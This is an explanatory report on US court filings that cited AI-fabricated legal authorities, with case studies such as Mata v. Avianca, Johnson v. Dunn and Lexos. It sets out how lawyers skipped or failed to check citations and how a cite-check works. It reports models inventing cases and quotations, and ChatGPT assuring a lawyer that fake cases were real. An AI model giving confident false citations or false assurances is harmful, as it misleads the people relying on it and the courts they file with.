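# Skipped review and failed review in court filings with AI-fabricated citations

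## How a false citation reaches a court and what checking it involves

Lawyers support their arguments by citing authorities, such as earlier court decisions and statutes. Since 2023, courts in the United States and elsewhere have dealt with a growing number of filings that cite nonexistent authorities or misstate the contents of real ones because a generative AI tool supplied the citation. The first such case to draw wide attention was Mata v. Avianca, in which a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that a database kept by the scholar Damien Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases by June 2026.

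Some of these filings reached court without anyone opening the cited authority. In others, someone may have looked it up and mistakenly accepted it as correct. The false citation looks the same either way, but only the second kind of case shows anything about how well people detect AI errors when they look for them. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of what a citation contains and how to check one.

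A case citation gives the location of a decision. In William & Mary Law School's example for students, Brown v. Board of Education, 347 U.S. 483 (1954), the decision begins on page 483 of volume 347 of the United States Reports. Lawyers call such a series of volumes a reporter. According to Georgetown Law Library, the same numbers retrieve the decision from Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial legal databases. Some decisions have a database number instead, such as 2019 WL 1396975. A lawyer who relies on one passage adds a second page number, the pinpoint or "pincite". In "60 F.3d 913, 915", an example reproduced by Salisbury University Libraries, the passage is on page 915. The filing usually also includes a quotation or a sentence stating what the court decided (its holding). Any of these parts can be false while the rest are true.

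### Why a language model produces plausible false citations

A false citation can get into a brief in a few steps. In Park v. Kim, a 2024 decision excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings Based on AI-Hallucinated Case*, a lawyer wanted a case to support a point about workers' compensation that she considered uncontroversial. After a long search found nothing, she asked ChatGPT, which produced "Matter of Bourguignon v. Coordinated Behavioral Health Servs., Inc., 114 A.D.3d 947". It was one of only two cases cited in her brief. The appeals court ordered her to submit a copy of the decision, but she could not because it does not exist.

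*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical explanation for that kind of answer, tracing plausible falsehoods to two stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns the distribution of language in a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a valid statement with the easier task of answering yes or no when asked whether a given statement is valid. They prove that, apart from small correction terms, the rate of false output is at least twice the error rate on the yes-or-no task. Models learn to classify spelling well because it follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

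In the second stage, developers refine the model and measure it largely with tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting it doesn't know. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, each model gave a different title that was believable but wrong.

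A model can reproduce the format of a case citation almost perfectly because the format is rigid and very common. But the volume and page numbers that go with a case name follow no pattern it could learn, and for an obscure case the training text may contain the link once or not at all. Invented academic references also mix real and false details. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a study by Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references from two older models and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. Many paired a real author with a title that nobody had written. The best-known fake in Mata, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", has a name similar to that of a real but unrelated 2008 case, Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings.

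Newer models err less often than the first ones, but the improvement has not been steady. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton University paper, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations it produced. About 25% were false in the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% in the mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o, and 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. They counted only citations that matched no real case or had the wrong name, so these figures leave out false quotations and holdings. Later models still lack some knowledge and may guess instead. The most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Claude Fable 5.1, answers 68% of the questions correctly, though the benchmark tests factual recall across many fields, not legal citations. Connecting a model to a legal database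 reduces errors but does not eliminate them. UNC Law Library quotes error rates of 17% to 33% from a 2025 article on such tools.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 makes the signer answerable for whatever the tool produced. At least one lawyer must sign every pleading, motion and other paper in a federal civil case, and people without a lawyer must sign for themselves (Richmond, 2025, *Rule 11 Signature Requirement*). Anyone who presents such a paper certifies, among other things, that after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a nonfrivolous argument for changing that law.

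The rule does not list the steps of a reasonable inquiry, and judges have been specifying them. The Second Circuit held in Park v. Kim that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that those authorities exist. Magistrate Judge Jason Robertson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma told filers in the court's *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings* (2026) that a reasonable inquiry requires human verification and that automated output alone is insufficient. Judge Parker of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York has filers certify that they have verified all cited sources for accuracy. Even when a lawyer volunteered to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware in 2026 that his use of AI had put multiple errors into a joint brief, the court issued an order to show cause, which requires a lawyer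 to explain why a sanction should not follow.

Rule 11 fits some false citations better than others. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, a government lawyer's AI-drafted brief attributed invented quotations and holdings to real decisions. Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers found the legal arguments themselves valid. Because Rule 11 applies to legal contentions, he preferred to reprimand the lawyer under the court's inherent authority, its general power to punish abuse of its process. A collection of only Rule 11 sanctions would miss this case, even though nobody had verified the quotations.

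Courts also differ in how much credit they give to checking. Berman (2026), in *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient*, compares two appellate opinions from the same spring. In Dec v. Mullin, the Seventh Circuit reminded lawyers that checking is "easier now than ever", since they can submit a whole brief to Westlaw or LexisNexis. In Williams v. Honl, the Oregon Court of Appeals wrote that letting AI generate a brief and then simply cite-checking it "bears no resemblance to the competent practice of law", so by that standard a lawyer could catch every false citation and still fall short.

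### Five kinds of citation error

Liu and colleagues sorted the errors they found in real filings into five kinds. They constructed the wrong-page example below for testing, and the other examples come from court filings.

| Kind of error | What is false | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | No decision matches the citation | A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" in a Nevada federal court |
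| Mismatched name | The name and the number belong to two different cases | A lawyer cited Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs. as 2019 WL 1396975, the number of Dolberry v. Jakob |
| Wrong page | The case is right, but the passage is not on the page given | "830 F.3d at 511" for a passage on page 514 |
| Misquotation | The quoted words do not appear in the decision | A plaintiff quoted Chambers v. NASCO on courts' power "to police themselves", in words that the decision does not contain |
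| Misstated holding | The decision does not support the point | A lawyer cited Blackwell v. Eskin for a rule about identifying defamatory statements, which the case does not discuss |

A single citation can contain more than one error. The brief in *Fivehouse* cited pages 295 and 296 of a Sierra Club decision that ends on page 295, for a proposition that appears nowhere in the decision.

The scheme is useful but not standard, and the number of fabricated citations counted in a brief depends partly on the definition used. UNC Law Library says there is still no agreed taxonomy and reports that Lexis plans to label four kinds of error, with none for a wrong page. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a study of AI-written legal research reports in China, uses three: failures of existence, fidelity and applicability. Judges also use their own definitions. In Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty, excerpted in The Volokh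 Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, the magistrate judge used "fabricated" only for cases that nobody could find by name, or that were not where the brief placed them and had nothing to do with its point. He excluded typographical errors, wrong names on otherwise correct citations and completely mischaracterized holdings.

An error also does not prove that AI wrote the citation. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a companion article by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, describes an appellate brief from before the spread of AI drafting that cites Vela v. City of Houston as 216 F.3d 659, when the correct volume is 276. A lookup would flag that typing mistake just as it would flag an invented citation.

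### The steps of a cite-check

Cite-checking is the traditional practice of looking up every authority a document cites and comparing it with what the document says about it. HeinOnline, a legal database publisher, includes checks of the bibliographic details, the support for each claim, the citation format and whether a cited case is still good law. The last two checks matter to a court but do little to expose a fabricated citation. Checking for fabrication consists of five steps.

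The first step is to look up the reference. The Texas State Law Library's *I can't find a case I looked up* recommends separate searches for the name alone and for the citation without the names. A real case with a mistyped number will turn up under its name, but an invented case should turn up in neither search. The lookup tool of the Free Law Project (2024), the nonprofit that runs the free database CourtListener, returns either the decision or a "not found" code. In Jimenez-Fogarty, the lawyer described a manual cross-check against legal databases as her usual process. The judge rejected the suggestion that she had followed it, because such a check would have "instantly" exposed the fakes.

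A lookup can, however, miss a real case or return a fake one. Among the correct citations that Liu and colleagues used for testing, 132 returned nothing on CourtListener, whose coverage is incomplete. An empty result in a free database is therefore a reason to search elsewhere, but a hurried checker may blame incomplete coverage when the case does not exist. A fake case has also appeared in paid databases at least once. The judge in Mata attached the fake Varghese opinion to his order as a warning, and Westlaw and Lexis both added its full text, with working links, then removed it a few days later.

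The second step is to check that the name of the case found matches the name cited. This takes seconds and exposes a mismatched citation. A checker who stops once the search returns a result will miss it. These first two steps need only a database index. The other three kinds of error cannot be detected without the opinion, so the third step is to open the decision.

The fourth step is to find the quotation in the opinion. A word search quickly exposes an invented sentence, but a small alteration is harder to notice. The misquotations that Liu and colleagues created for testing replace one or two words with near-synonyms, so a reader who compares only the general sense will see no difference. Confirming the page requires a copy with the reporter's page numbers, which free versions often lack. Nearly a fifth of the opinions that the researchers' software retrieved had no usable text or no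 page numbers.

The last step is to read enough of the decision to test the proposition. A keyword search can't do this, because the words of a misstated holding may all appear in the opinion, attached to a different conclusion. The checker has to know what question the court was answering. In *Fivehouse*, the brief cited a Fourth Circuit decision, *Dow AgroSciences v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, as authority on adding documents to an agency's record. The case is actually about whether a court could review a certain agency opinion, which a person would learn only by reading it.

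Estimates of how long this checking takes are weak, and neither of the two given here comes from timing people at work. Lucio, a vendor of legal AI, estimates in its guide *How Senior Lawyers Can Verify AI Legal Research Against Citation Hallucinations* that confirming a case exists takes two to three minutes per citation, and checking the quotation and holding takes another five to seven. At those rates, a brief with 25 citations needs about an hour for the lookups and three to four hours for the full check. A columnist at Above the Law, a legal news site, supposes that 25 citations could take eight hours, or about 19 minutes each. Only Lucio separates the two tasks, and it estimates that checking the quotation and holding takes more than twice as long as the lookup. If that is roughly right, a checker short of time has a reason to stop after confirming that the case exists.

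Access costs vary even more. Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases routinely charge up to $100 per query. CourtListener is free, and Texas residents can use another database, Fastcase, with a free library account. The ABA Journal lists automated checkers that range from free to $19.99 per document. People without lawyers are the least likely to have a subscription. They can often complete the first two steps but then find the opinion behind a paywall.

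### Sorting the cases by one test

The cases differ in whether a person compared the false element of the citation with its source. In a failed review, someone made or attempted that comparison and passed the citation as correct. In a skipped review, nobody attempted it or tested the citation in any other way. Partial checks and machine checks fall between the two. In a partial check, a person tested a different element of the citation. In a machine check, only an AI tool tested the citation, and no person opened the authority.

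For example, the brief cited Dow AgroSciences, 637 F.3d at 268, a real page of a real decision, and quoted it as holding that "[t]he APA does not provide for a broad right of discovery". (The APA is the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs challenges to federal agencies.) That sentence is nowhere in the opinion. The lawyer testified that he did not go back and verify the quotations, so this was a skipped review. The other three variants are hypothetical. If an assistant had typed the number into Westlaw, seen the right case name and ticked the citation off, that would have been a partial check, because the case was real and only the quotation was false. If the lawyer had pasted the brief into a second AI tool, been told that all quotations were accurate and filed it, that would have been a machine check. If a colleague had opened the decision at page 268, looked for the sentence, found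 a passage on a related subject and decided that it was close enough, that would have been a failed review. It is the only failed review of the four because only there would the result have depended on a person's ability to notice the error.

How a database lookup is classified depends on what is false. If only the quotation is false, looking up the citation is just a partial check. If the whole case is invented, the lookup is the check that matters, and a person who gets no result, blames the database and leaves the citation in has carried out a failed review. Each false element is therefore classified separately, and one brief can contain both skipped and failed reviews.

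Reading a draft, however carefully, does not check its citations, because a false citation in the correct format looks exactly like a true one. After the *Fivehouse* brief came to light, the US Attorney told his staff to verify each quotation "with your eyes in an actual case". Lexos v. Overstock, a Kansas case described in Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*, shows that several signatures on a brief are little evidence that anyone checked its citations. Two of the sanctioned lawyers had not read the documents before filing. The company's local counsel had read them but did not check the citations, although he had found a citation error in an earlier brief in the same case.

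## Filings in which nobody opened the cited authorities

### Mata v. Avianca

Two lawyers produced the false filing in Mata v. Avianca, and only one tried to check anything. Roberto Mata had sued the airline over a knee injury from a serving cart on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Steven Schwartz, of the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, had handled the case from the start but was not admitted to practice in the federal court hearing it, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the papers while Schwartz kept doing the legal work.

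In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel reconstructed the research from the lawyers' testimony and Schwartz's ChatGPT history. The firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account, and its Fastcase subscription gave limited access to federal cases. When his Fastcase searches failed, Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he had heard about from the press and his family and took for "a super search engine". He first told it to argue that an airline's bankruptcy suspends the treaty's time limit, and it produced an argument that cited no cases. He then asked for case law, for specific holdings and for "more cases", and received summaries and excerpts of decisions that fitted each request, but never the full text of any decision.

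The resulting paper, filed on March 1, 2023, cited six decisions that both lawyers later acknowledged were made up. Of the real decisions it cited, Castel found that only one fully supported the point it was cited for and another supported its point in part.

LoDuca read every page of the draft before signing it under penalty of perjury, but this still counts as a skipped review because he opened none of the cited cases. He testified that he was "basically looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors. There was no evidence that he asked Schwartz anything about the research. He had worked with Schwartz for more than twenty-five years and assumed the work was reliable.

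Schwartz's part is harder to classify. He testified that he had looked for the full text of Varghese and "couldn't find it", but cited it anyway because he did not believe that ChatGPT could make up a case. Castel noted that Schwartz might have searched before the March filing or before a second filing in April. If he searched before the March filing, his review failed, because he explained away the empty result that should have exposed the fake. If he searched only in April, nobody had checked Varghese when it was first cited to the court. Schwartz also said that he had confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase, but Castel records no search for the other five fakes before the March filing.

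The lawyers then had several chances to check the cases. On March 15 Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not locate most of them. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but thought the missing cases might be unpublished or hard to get. In April Judge Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. Schwartz prepared an affidavit attaching what he had for eight of them, mostly excerpts, and LoDuca signed it. In Castel's view, even the opening passages of the fake Varghese opinion would have alerted a reader. The opinion starts as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight.

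Schwartz's screenshots also show him asking ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". ChatGPT replied that the cases were real and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis. Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when this happened. His affidavit of May 25 suggested that the answers had reassured him before he submitted the cases, which would mean he had used ChatGPT to check them. On June 6 he said that he had asked only after the judge's order to show cause of May 4, when he already suspected that Varghese was fake. If so, the exchange played no part in checking either filing. The screenshots were undated and Castel did not settle the timing, but he treated the contradiction as evidence of bad faith.

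Castel's reasoning may give a later lawyer who searched for a cited case and found nothing a motive to say that he never looked. Castel could sanction Schwartz and LoDuca on his own initiative only if they had acted in bad faith, and he wrote that "poor and sloppy research" alone would not have met that standard. He counted it against Schwartz that he had searched, found nothing and kept quiet about it. Claiming not to have looked is not much safer, though, because Castel also found bad faith in LoDuca's failure to make any inquiry at all.

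### Signers who relied on one another

Later cases often involve more signatures. A lawyer from another state may need the court's permission to appear in a single case (admission pro hac vice), and a local lawyer then signs the papers too. Supervising partners also add their names. In Wadsworth v. Walmart, Johnson v. Dunn and Lexos v. Overstock, thirteen lawyers' names appeared on papers with false citations, and by their own accounts, none of them had checked those citations against their sources.

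In January 2025, three of the plaintiffs' lawyers in Wadsworth, a suit over a fire, filed motions to keep certain evidence out of the trial. Eight of the nine cases cited did not exist. The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) traces them to Rudwin Ayala of the firm Morgan & Morgan. He had uploaded his draft to the firm's own AI tool with requests such as "add more case law regarding motions in limine", and he used the results without looking them up. His supervisor, T. Michael Morgan, had only suggested one term to exclude, and Taly Goody, the local counsel, had no part in the motions. Neither appears to have received a copy before filing, but the motions carried all three lawyers' electronic signatures.

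Reading the motions might have been enough to raise suspicion. Judge Kelly Rankin pointed out that the invented cases had no pinpoint pages, and that those with Westlaw or Lexis numbers gave only a year where the standard format requires a full date. He also noticed that Ayala's other filings in the case cited real decisions, many with Westlaw numbers, so Ayala, unlike Schwartz, seems to have had access to a proper database. Morgan (2025), in *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause*, called the prospect of a court relying on invented cases "a nauseatingly frightening thought". Rankin thought Morgan's reliance on Ayala's experience "understandable" but still fined Morgan, because a signer cannot delegate the duty to make a reasonable inquiry.

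In Johnson v. Dunn, lawyers at the firm Butler Snow were defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner's suit. William Cranford drafted two motions in May 2025 and sent them to two partners. One partner, his supervisor Matthew Reeves, added five false citations from ChatGPT, four to one motion and one to the other, without looking any of them up. According to the firm's explanation in ABA Journal's *AI-hallucinated cases end up in more court filings*, Reeves wanted cases for a position he considered well established. Cranford trusted the additions, read them for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions.

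The other partner, William Lunsford, did not read the first motion. He looked mainly at the facts and headings of the second, and replied within about fifteen minutes of receiving it that he had no changes. The papers also listed Daniel Chism, who had been copied on the emails but had reviewed nothing, and Lynette Potter, whom Cranford had included by mistake.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) suggests that this was normal for the group. Cranford said that he did not typically check citations added by the two partners. Lunsford described a "mutual understanding" that whoever adds an authority makes sure it is accurate. This works only if that person has opened the authority. Reeves had not opened the ones he added, and his colleagues did not know that the citations came from ChatGPT. Judge Anna Manasco found that all three had assumed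 the draft was true or that somebody else would check it. She added that even a spot check would have revealed the problem.

Lexos, the patent case in Kansas, had five signers. Lexos Media IP's *Response to Show Cause Order* (2026) includes a separate declaration from each of them, which together give an unusually full account of who did what. Sandeep Seth, who practiced alone with one paralegal, wrote the brief against excluding his side's technical expert. He consulted ChatGPT twice. The second time, he told it to take the role of a judge and write an order in his client's favor "with caselaw support", and he checked none of what it returned.

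None of the other four lawyers opened the cited authorities. Christopher Joe, the lead lawyer, never looked at the brief, and neither did Kenneth Kula, who was abroad on a family vacation when it was filed. Michael Doell, an associate, added exhibit numbers and suggested small typographical corrections, and nobody expected him to question the work of a co-counsel with thirty years' experience. David Cooper, the local counsel, read the draft on the day it was due and saw nothing in the citations that made him check them.

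The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Memorandum and Order* (2026) lists eleven problems in that brief, three of which recur in a second brief. Only one was a case that did not exist, and another was a real case with the wrong citation. The other nine were false quotations or holdings attributed to real, correctly cited decisions. A quick lookup of the case numbers would have exposed only two of the eleven problems.

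Cooper's declaration also suggests that a careful reader like him checks a citation when something looks wrong. He had found an incomplete citation in an earlier brief, located the case and corrected the reference. Checking on that basis does little to catch false citations in the correct format.

Joe, Kula and Doell worked at a firm that banned using AI to draft court papers. The ban did not cover Seth, their co-counsel, who worked elsewhere, and the firm's lawyers did not check his citations. Judge Julie Robinson ordered Joe to set up procedures for verifying authorities, because a ban alone would not protect the firm from a co-counsel's mistakes.

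In Dehghani v. Castro, Felipe Millan, the only lawyer sanctioned, represented a woman challenging her detention in New Mexico. He told the judge that he "did not have the time to devote to the project" and had found a contract lawyer through a company called Lawclerk to write the brief. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes his admission that he neither read nor verified the cases, "trusting that the licensed lawyer from Lawclerk would perform her work" competently. The government's lawyers could not locate "numerous" of them, and Millan confirmed that the cases on the judge's list did not exist. His admission about his own conduct does not establish whether the contract lawyer had tried to check anything.

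Government Technology reports that Magistrate Judge Damian Martínez fined Millan $1,500 and ordered a report to disciplinary bodies and a one-hour course on the ethics of using AI. Millan objected, but the district judge upheld the order in *Dehghani v. Castro* (2025). Ropes & Gray, a law firm that summarizes court orders on AI, quotes another New Mexico judge who described a lawyer's "real failure" as one of "delegation, diligence, and response".

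Some lawyers take precautions when they hire someone else to write a brief. The lawyer in *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security* stressed that her contract writer was well qualified, and her firm had forwarded the writer a court's announcement about AI in filings. Forwarding the announcement warned the writer of the risk but did not verify any of the citations.

Both sides submitted faulty filings in Withers v. City of Aberdeen. Tom Withers, a lawyer, sued the Mississippi city for payment for his work seeking financing for a solar project. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) raised "serious concerns" that both parties had cited fictitious authorities. Each side had one out-of-state lawyer and one local counsel. ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports that Judge Sharion Aycock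 found invented citations in several filings and removed all four lawyers from the case in June 2026.

Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* quotes Aycock as calling the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp when acting as local counsel". The term implies signing without any independent inquiry. This finding is less precise than those in Lexos, where each signer said how much of the brief he had read.

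### The reasons lawyers gave, and which ones judges accepted

These six cases do not support treating the size of a penalty as a measure of how badly a lawyer neglected to check the citations.

| Case | Lawyer | Part in the filing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mata | Schwartz | Wrote it with ChatGPT | $5,000, shared with LoDuca and the firm |
| Mata | LoDuca | Read it for style and signed | Same shared $5,000 |
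| Wadsworth | Ayala | Wrote it and added the cases with AI | $3,000 and removal |
| Wadsworth | Morgan, Goody | Did not see it | $1,000 each |
| Johnson | Reeves | Added the citations from ChatGPT | Reprimand, removal, referral to licensing bodies |
| Johnson | Cranford | Drafted, proofread and filed | Same as Reeves |
| Johnson | Lunsford | Skimmed one motion of two | Same as Reeves |
| Lexos | Seth | Wrote it with ChatGPT | $5,000, removal, duty to report himself |
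| Lexos | Joe, Kula | Did not read it | $3,000 each |
| Lexos | Cooper | Read it and filed | $1,000 |
| Lexos | Doell | Made minor edits | None beyond the finding of a violation |
| Dehghani | Millan | Hired the writer and signed | $1,500, report to the bar, ethics course |
| Withers | Wilson, Williams | Out-of-state counsel | $3,500 and $2,500, removal |
| Withers | Ridgeway, McClinton | Local counsel | $1,000 each, removal |

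Joe and Kula paid three times as much as Cooper, although none of the three had checked a citation. Judge Robinson fined Joe and Kula more partly because they had not accepted responsibility or shown remorse. In *Johnson*, Judge Manasco treated all three lawyers alike and imposed no fine, because she thought that fines had not worked. *Reasonable or Overreach*, published by EDRM, an organization that sets standards for handling electronic evidence, uses *Johnson* to argue for a more calibrated approach. Sanctions depend on candor, seniority and the judge's view of deterrence, as well as on what the lawyer did to the draft.

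One explanation was lack of time. Seth wrote the Lexos brief while his mother and aunt were in the hospital, and both later died. Robinson accepted this and expressed sympathy, but she held that he could have asked for an extension or turned to one of his four co-counsel. Neither step would have required him to tell anyone about ChatGPT. Millan also said he lacked time for the project, but this excuse was no more successful, because he could have read the cases in the finished brief even if he could not write it himself.

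Judges generally believed lawyers who said that they had trusted a colleague and had not known about the AI, but did not excuse them. Rankin and Robinson applied an objective test, which asks what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so an honest mistake about a colleague's work did not matter. Manasco had to meet a stricter standard because Rule 11 does not apply to discovery motions like those in Johnson. Under the court's inherent authority, she needed to find something equivalent to bad faith, and she found it in the indifference of lawyers who had made no effort to check. Castel discounted LoDuca's trust in Schwartz because LoDuca knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law and with the treaty, and so had grounds for doubt.

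The least successful explanation was not knowing that AI invents cases. Schwartz, writing in 2023, had the best claim to it. He said that he "still could not fathom" that ChatGPT could invent cases until the order to show cause of May 4. Castel called this "highly dubious" because by then Schwartz had read Avianca's brief, failed to find two of the cases and understood that the judge could not find them either. The finding concerns what Schwartz knew by late April. It does not rule out that he honestly took ChatGPT for a search engine in March.

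That excuse was weaker by July 2025, when Seth filed his brief. He described himself as an untrained novice who had used ChatGPT for the first time. Robinson replied that a competent lawyer should have known the risk by then, and she counted his use of a tool he did not understand as an aggravating circumstance. Seth also said that he had meant to check the citations before filing but did not, either because he believed he already had or because he was distracted. If that is true, ignorance of AI was not the main cause, since he would have caught the invented authorities by trying to open each one, even if he did not know that AI could fabricate them.

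Reeves's firm, Butler Snow, had warned its lawyers by email in June 2023 that AI output could look perfectly researched and be wholly inaccurate, and it required them to check that output fully by traditional methods. Reeves told the court that he knew of the firm's limits on AI and had not followed them. He knew far more about the technology than Schwartz did, but both filed cases they had not read. Warnings may make lawyers less likely to skip the check, but the Johnson case shows that a lawyer who has been warned can still skip it.

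Confidence in the legal point may matter more. Reeves and the lawyer in Park v. Kim were both looking for support for positions they thought settled. Butler Snow later observed that its legal propositions were correct and only the citations were wrong. Manasco refused to give credit for "a stroke of pure luck", and feared that doing so would encourage lawyers "who are already confident in their legal conclusion". Lawyers who are sure of the law have less reason to read the cases they cite for it, which would explain why some of these citations went unread in short, routine motions, although the lawyers' own statements are the only evidence of what they were thinking.

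Judges could test parts of these accounts. Seth claimed that about 95% of his brief was his own work. Robinson compared it with the corrected version and found that, apart from generic references to the standard for expert testimony, every citation had come from ChatGPT. A lawyer's claim that nobody checked the citations is harder to test. The orders in Mata, Wadsworth and Johnson rely on declarations and testimony, with no logs of Westlaw or Lexis searches. An admission of carelessness is usually credible because it exposes the lawyer to punishment, but the rest of the lawyer's account may still be false. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense et al*, the government lawyer admitted that he had not verified the quotations, and the magistrate judge still found that the lawyer had lacked candor with the court.

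### The same lapse without AI

In Gutierrez v. Lorenzo Food Group, a 2026 case in the federal district court in New Jersey, a paralegal rather than an AI tool attached quotations to the wrong cases. The lawyer who signed the brief had reviewed only the first draft.

In Lexos, as in Johnson, the signing lawyer knew an early version of the document, another person changed the citations, and the signer did not compare the final version with the sources. The two cases also overlap in the type of error. One of the eleven problems in Lexos was a genuine sentence from Daubert v. Merrell Dow, the Supreme Court's leading decision on expert evidence, which the brief attributed to a Tenth Circuit criminal case. Opening the cited decision and searching for the words would have revealed that mistake, whether software or a paralegal had made it.

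Gutierrez is a single case, so it cannot show how common such lapses are, but the law on them is much older than ChatGPT. The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming relied on a 1989 Supreme Court decision for the rule that a signer's duty is nondelegable. It also relied on a 1990 appeals ruling that upheld sanctions against a lawyer for improperly relying on others, and on a 2023 North Carolina decision that fined a local counsel $2,500 for acting as a "rubber stamp". Courts probably developed these rules because some lawyers signed filings they had not read.

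Better evidence comes from Butler Snow's attempt to find out whether the Johnson citations were an isolated problem. The firm hired another law firm, Morgan Lewis, to verify the citations in filings since April 2023 that carried any of the five lawyers' names, in Alabama's federal courts and the federal appeals court above them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, twenty-eight lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabricated authorities, and no real ones unrelated to the point they were cited for.

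Yet Cranford and Lunsford had described not checking a partner's additions as their normal practice. Lunsford explained that the authorities he or Reeves added mostly came from earlier briefs. If both accounts are right, the group had skipped this check for years with little visible harm because the added material was sound. The practice became dangerous when one partner took his citations from ChatGPT and the others still didn't check them. The audit is limited evidence for this, because Butler Snow paid for it while facing possible sanctions, and it tested whether the citations were correct, not whether anyone had opened the cited authorities before filing.

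On this view, lawyers were already signing unchecked work before AI, but AI made the habit far more harmful. A paralegal who confuses two quotations is working from quotations that exist, and is unlikely to get most of a brief wrong. In Wadsworth, eight of the nine cases did not exist, and a single tool supplied all eight. AI also removes a safeguard that delegation used to depend on. An assistant or junior lawyer who does the research by hand has normally opened the decision, even if the signer has not. Seth and Reeves had never seen the cases they passed on, and their colleagues could not tell this from the drafts.

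Robinson drew the same distinction in her order. Seth had promised never again to use AI to find case law, but she found the promise insufficient because the violation was using a tool he did not understand and failing to check its results. A lawyer who gave up AI but kept signing filings without reading the cited cases could still make the kind of mistake made in Gutierrez.

These cases cannot show whether AI has also made lawyers skip the check more often. A judge has no reason to ask how a brief was prepared if its citations are correct. Lawyers could have skipped the check just as often before 2023, with the habit becoming visible only when unchecked briefs began to contain fabricated citations.

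## Filings checked only by another AI tool

Some lawyers who filed fabricated citations told the judge that they had checked the brief with another AI tool. Such a check is more than Seth or Reeves did, because it is meant to catch errors, but no person opened the cited decisions. If the tool misses a false citation, that shows how reliable the tool is and how much the lawyer trusted it.

When a lawyer says "I checked it" but used only another AI tool, a researcher who takes the statement at face value would wrongly record that a person checked the citations and missed the error. Recording the case simply as skipped review would hide the fact that the lawyer thought the citations had passed a check.

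Lawyers in four cases from 2025 and 2026 said they had used AI to check or correct citations. The judges seem to have accepted two of these accounts, but there are good reasons to doubt the other two.

### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

Steven Feldman gave the most elaborate account of a machine check, and the judge did not believe most of it. Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of many sellers that a toy company had sued in New York for trademark infringement and unfair competition. In June 2025 he asked the court to dismiss the suit. A lawyer for another defendant found that at least 13 of the cases in Feldman's brief did not exist and that eight real ones did not contain the words he quoted. Feldman later put the number of nonexistent cases at 14 out of 60.

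In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla recounts the lawyer's sworn testimony from that August. He said he had no subscription to Westlaw or Lexis and "didn't have the time" to use them at a law library. He found cases through Google and vLex, a research platform with AI features. To check the brief, he ran some of its arguments through vLex, used a second AI product, Paxton AI, as a cite checker, and finally "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He admitted that he had not fully cite-checked the brief himself.

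Feldman suggested that the errors had entered during this review and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla rejected this as incoherent and accepted only that AI had invented the authorities. Feldman's account had also changed. In June he had told the other defendant's lawyer that his tools "did not flag the inaccuracies", which would mean that the errors were there before the tools ran, but by August he was saying that the tools had introduced them.

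The only evidence for the three rounds of review is therefore the testimony of a witness whom the judge found unreliable. Either the machine check took place and failed badly, or the review was skipped. In both cases, no person compared the 14 cases with a source.

Feldman's next two filings had similar problems. In his reply to the order to show cause, he attributed to Mata a sentence that came from a 2023 article about the case. He said he had used NotebookLM, another AI tool, to confirm that his text matched "the information that I had". If the article was among his materials, that check could have passed the quotation by comparing it with the article instead of Mata. Failla concluded that AI had simply generated the citation.

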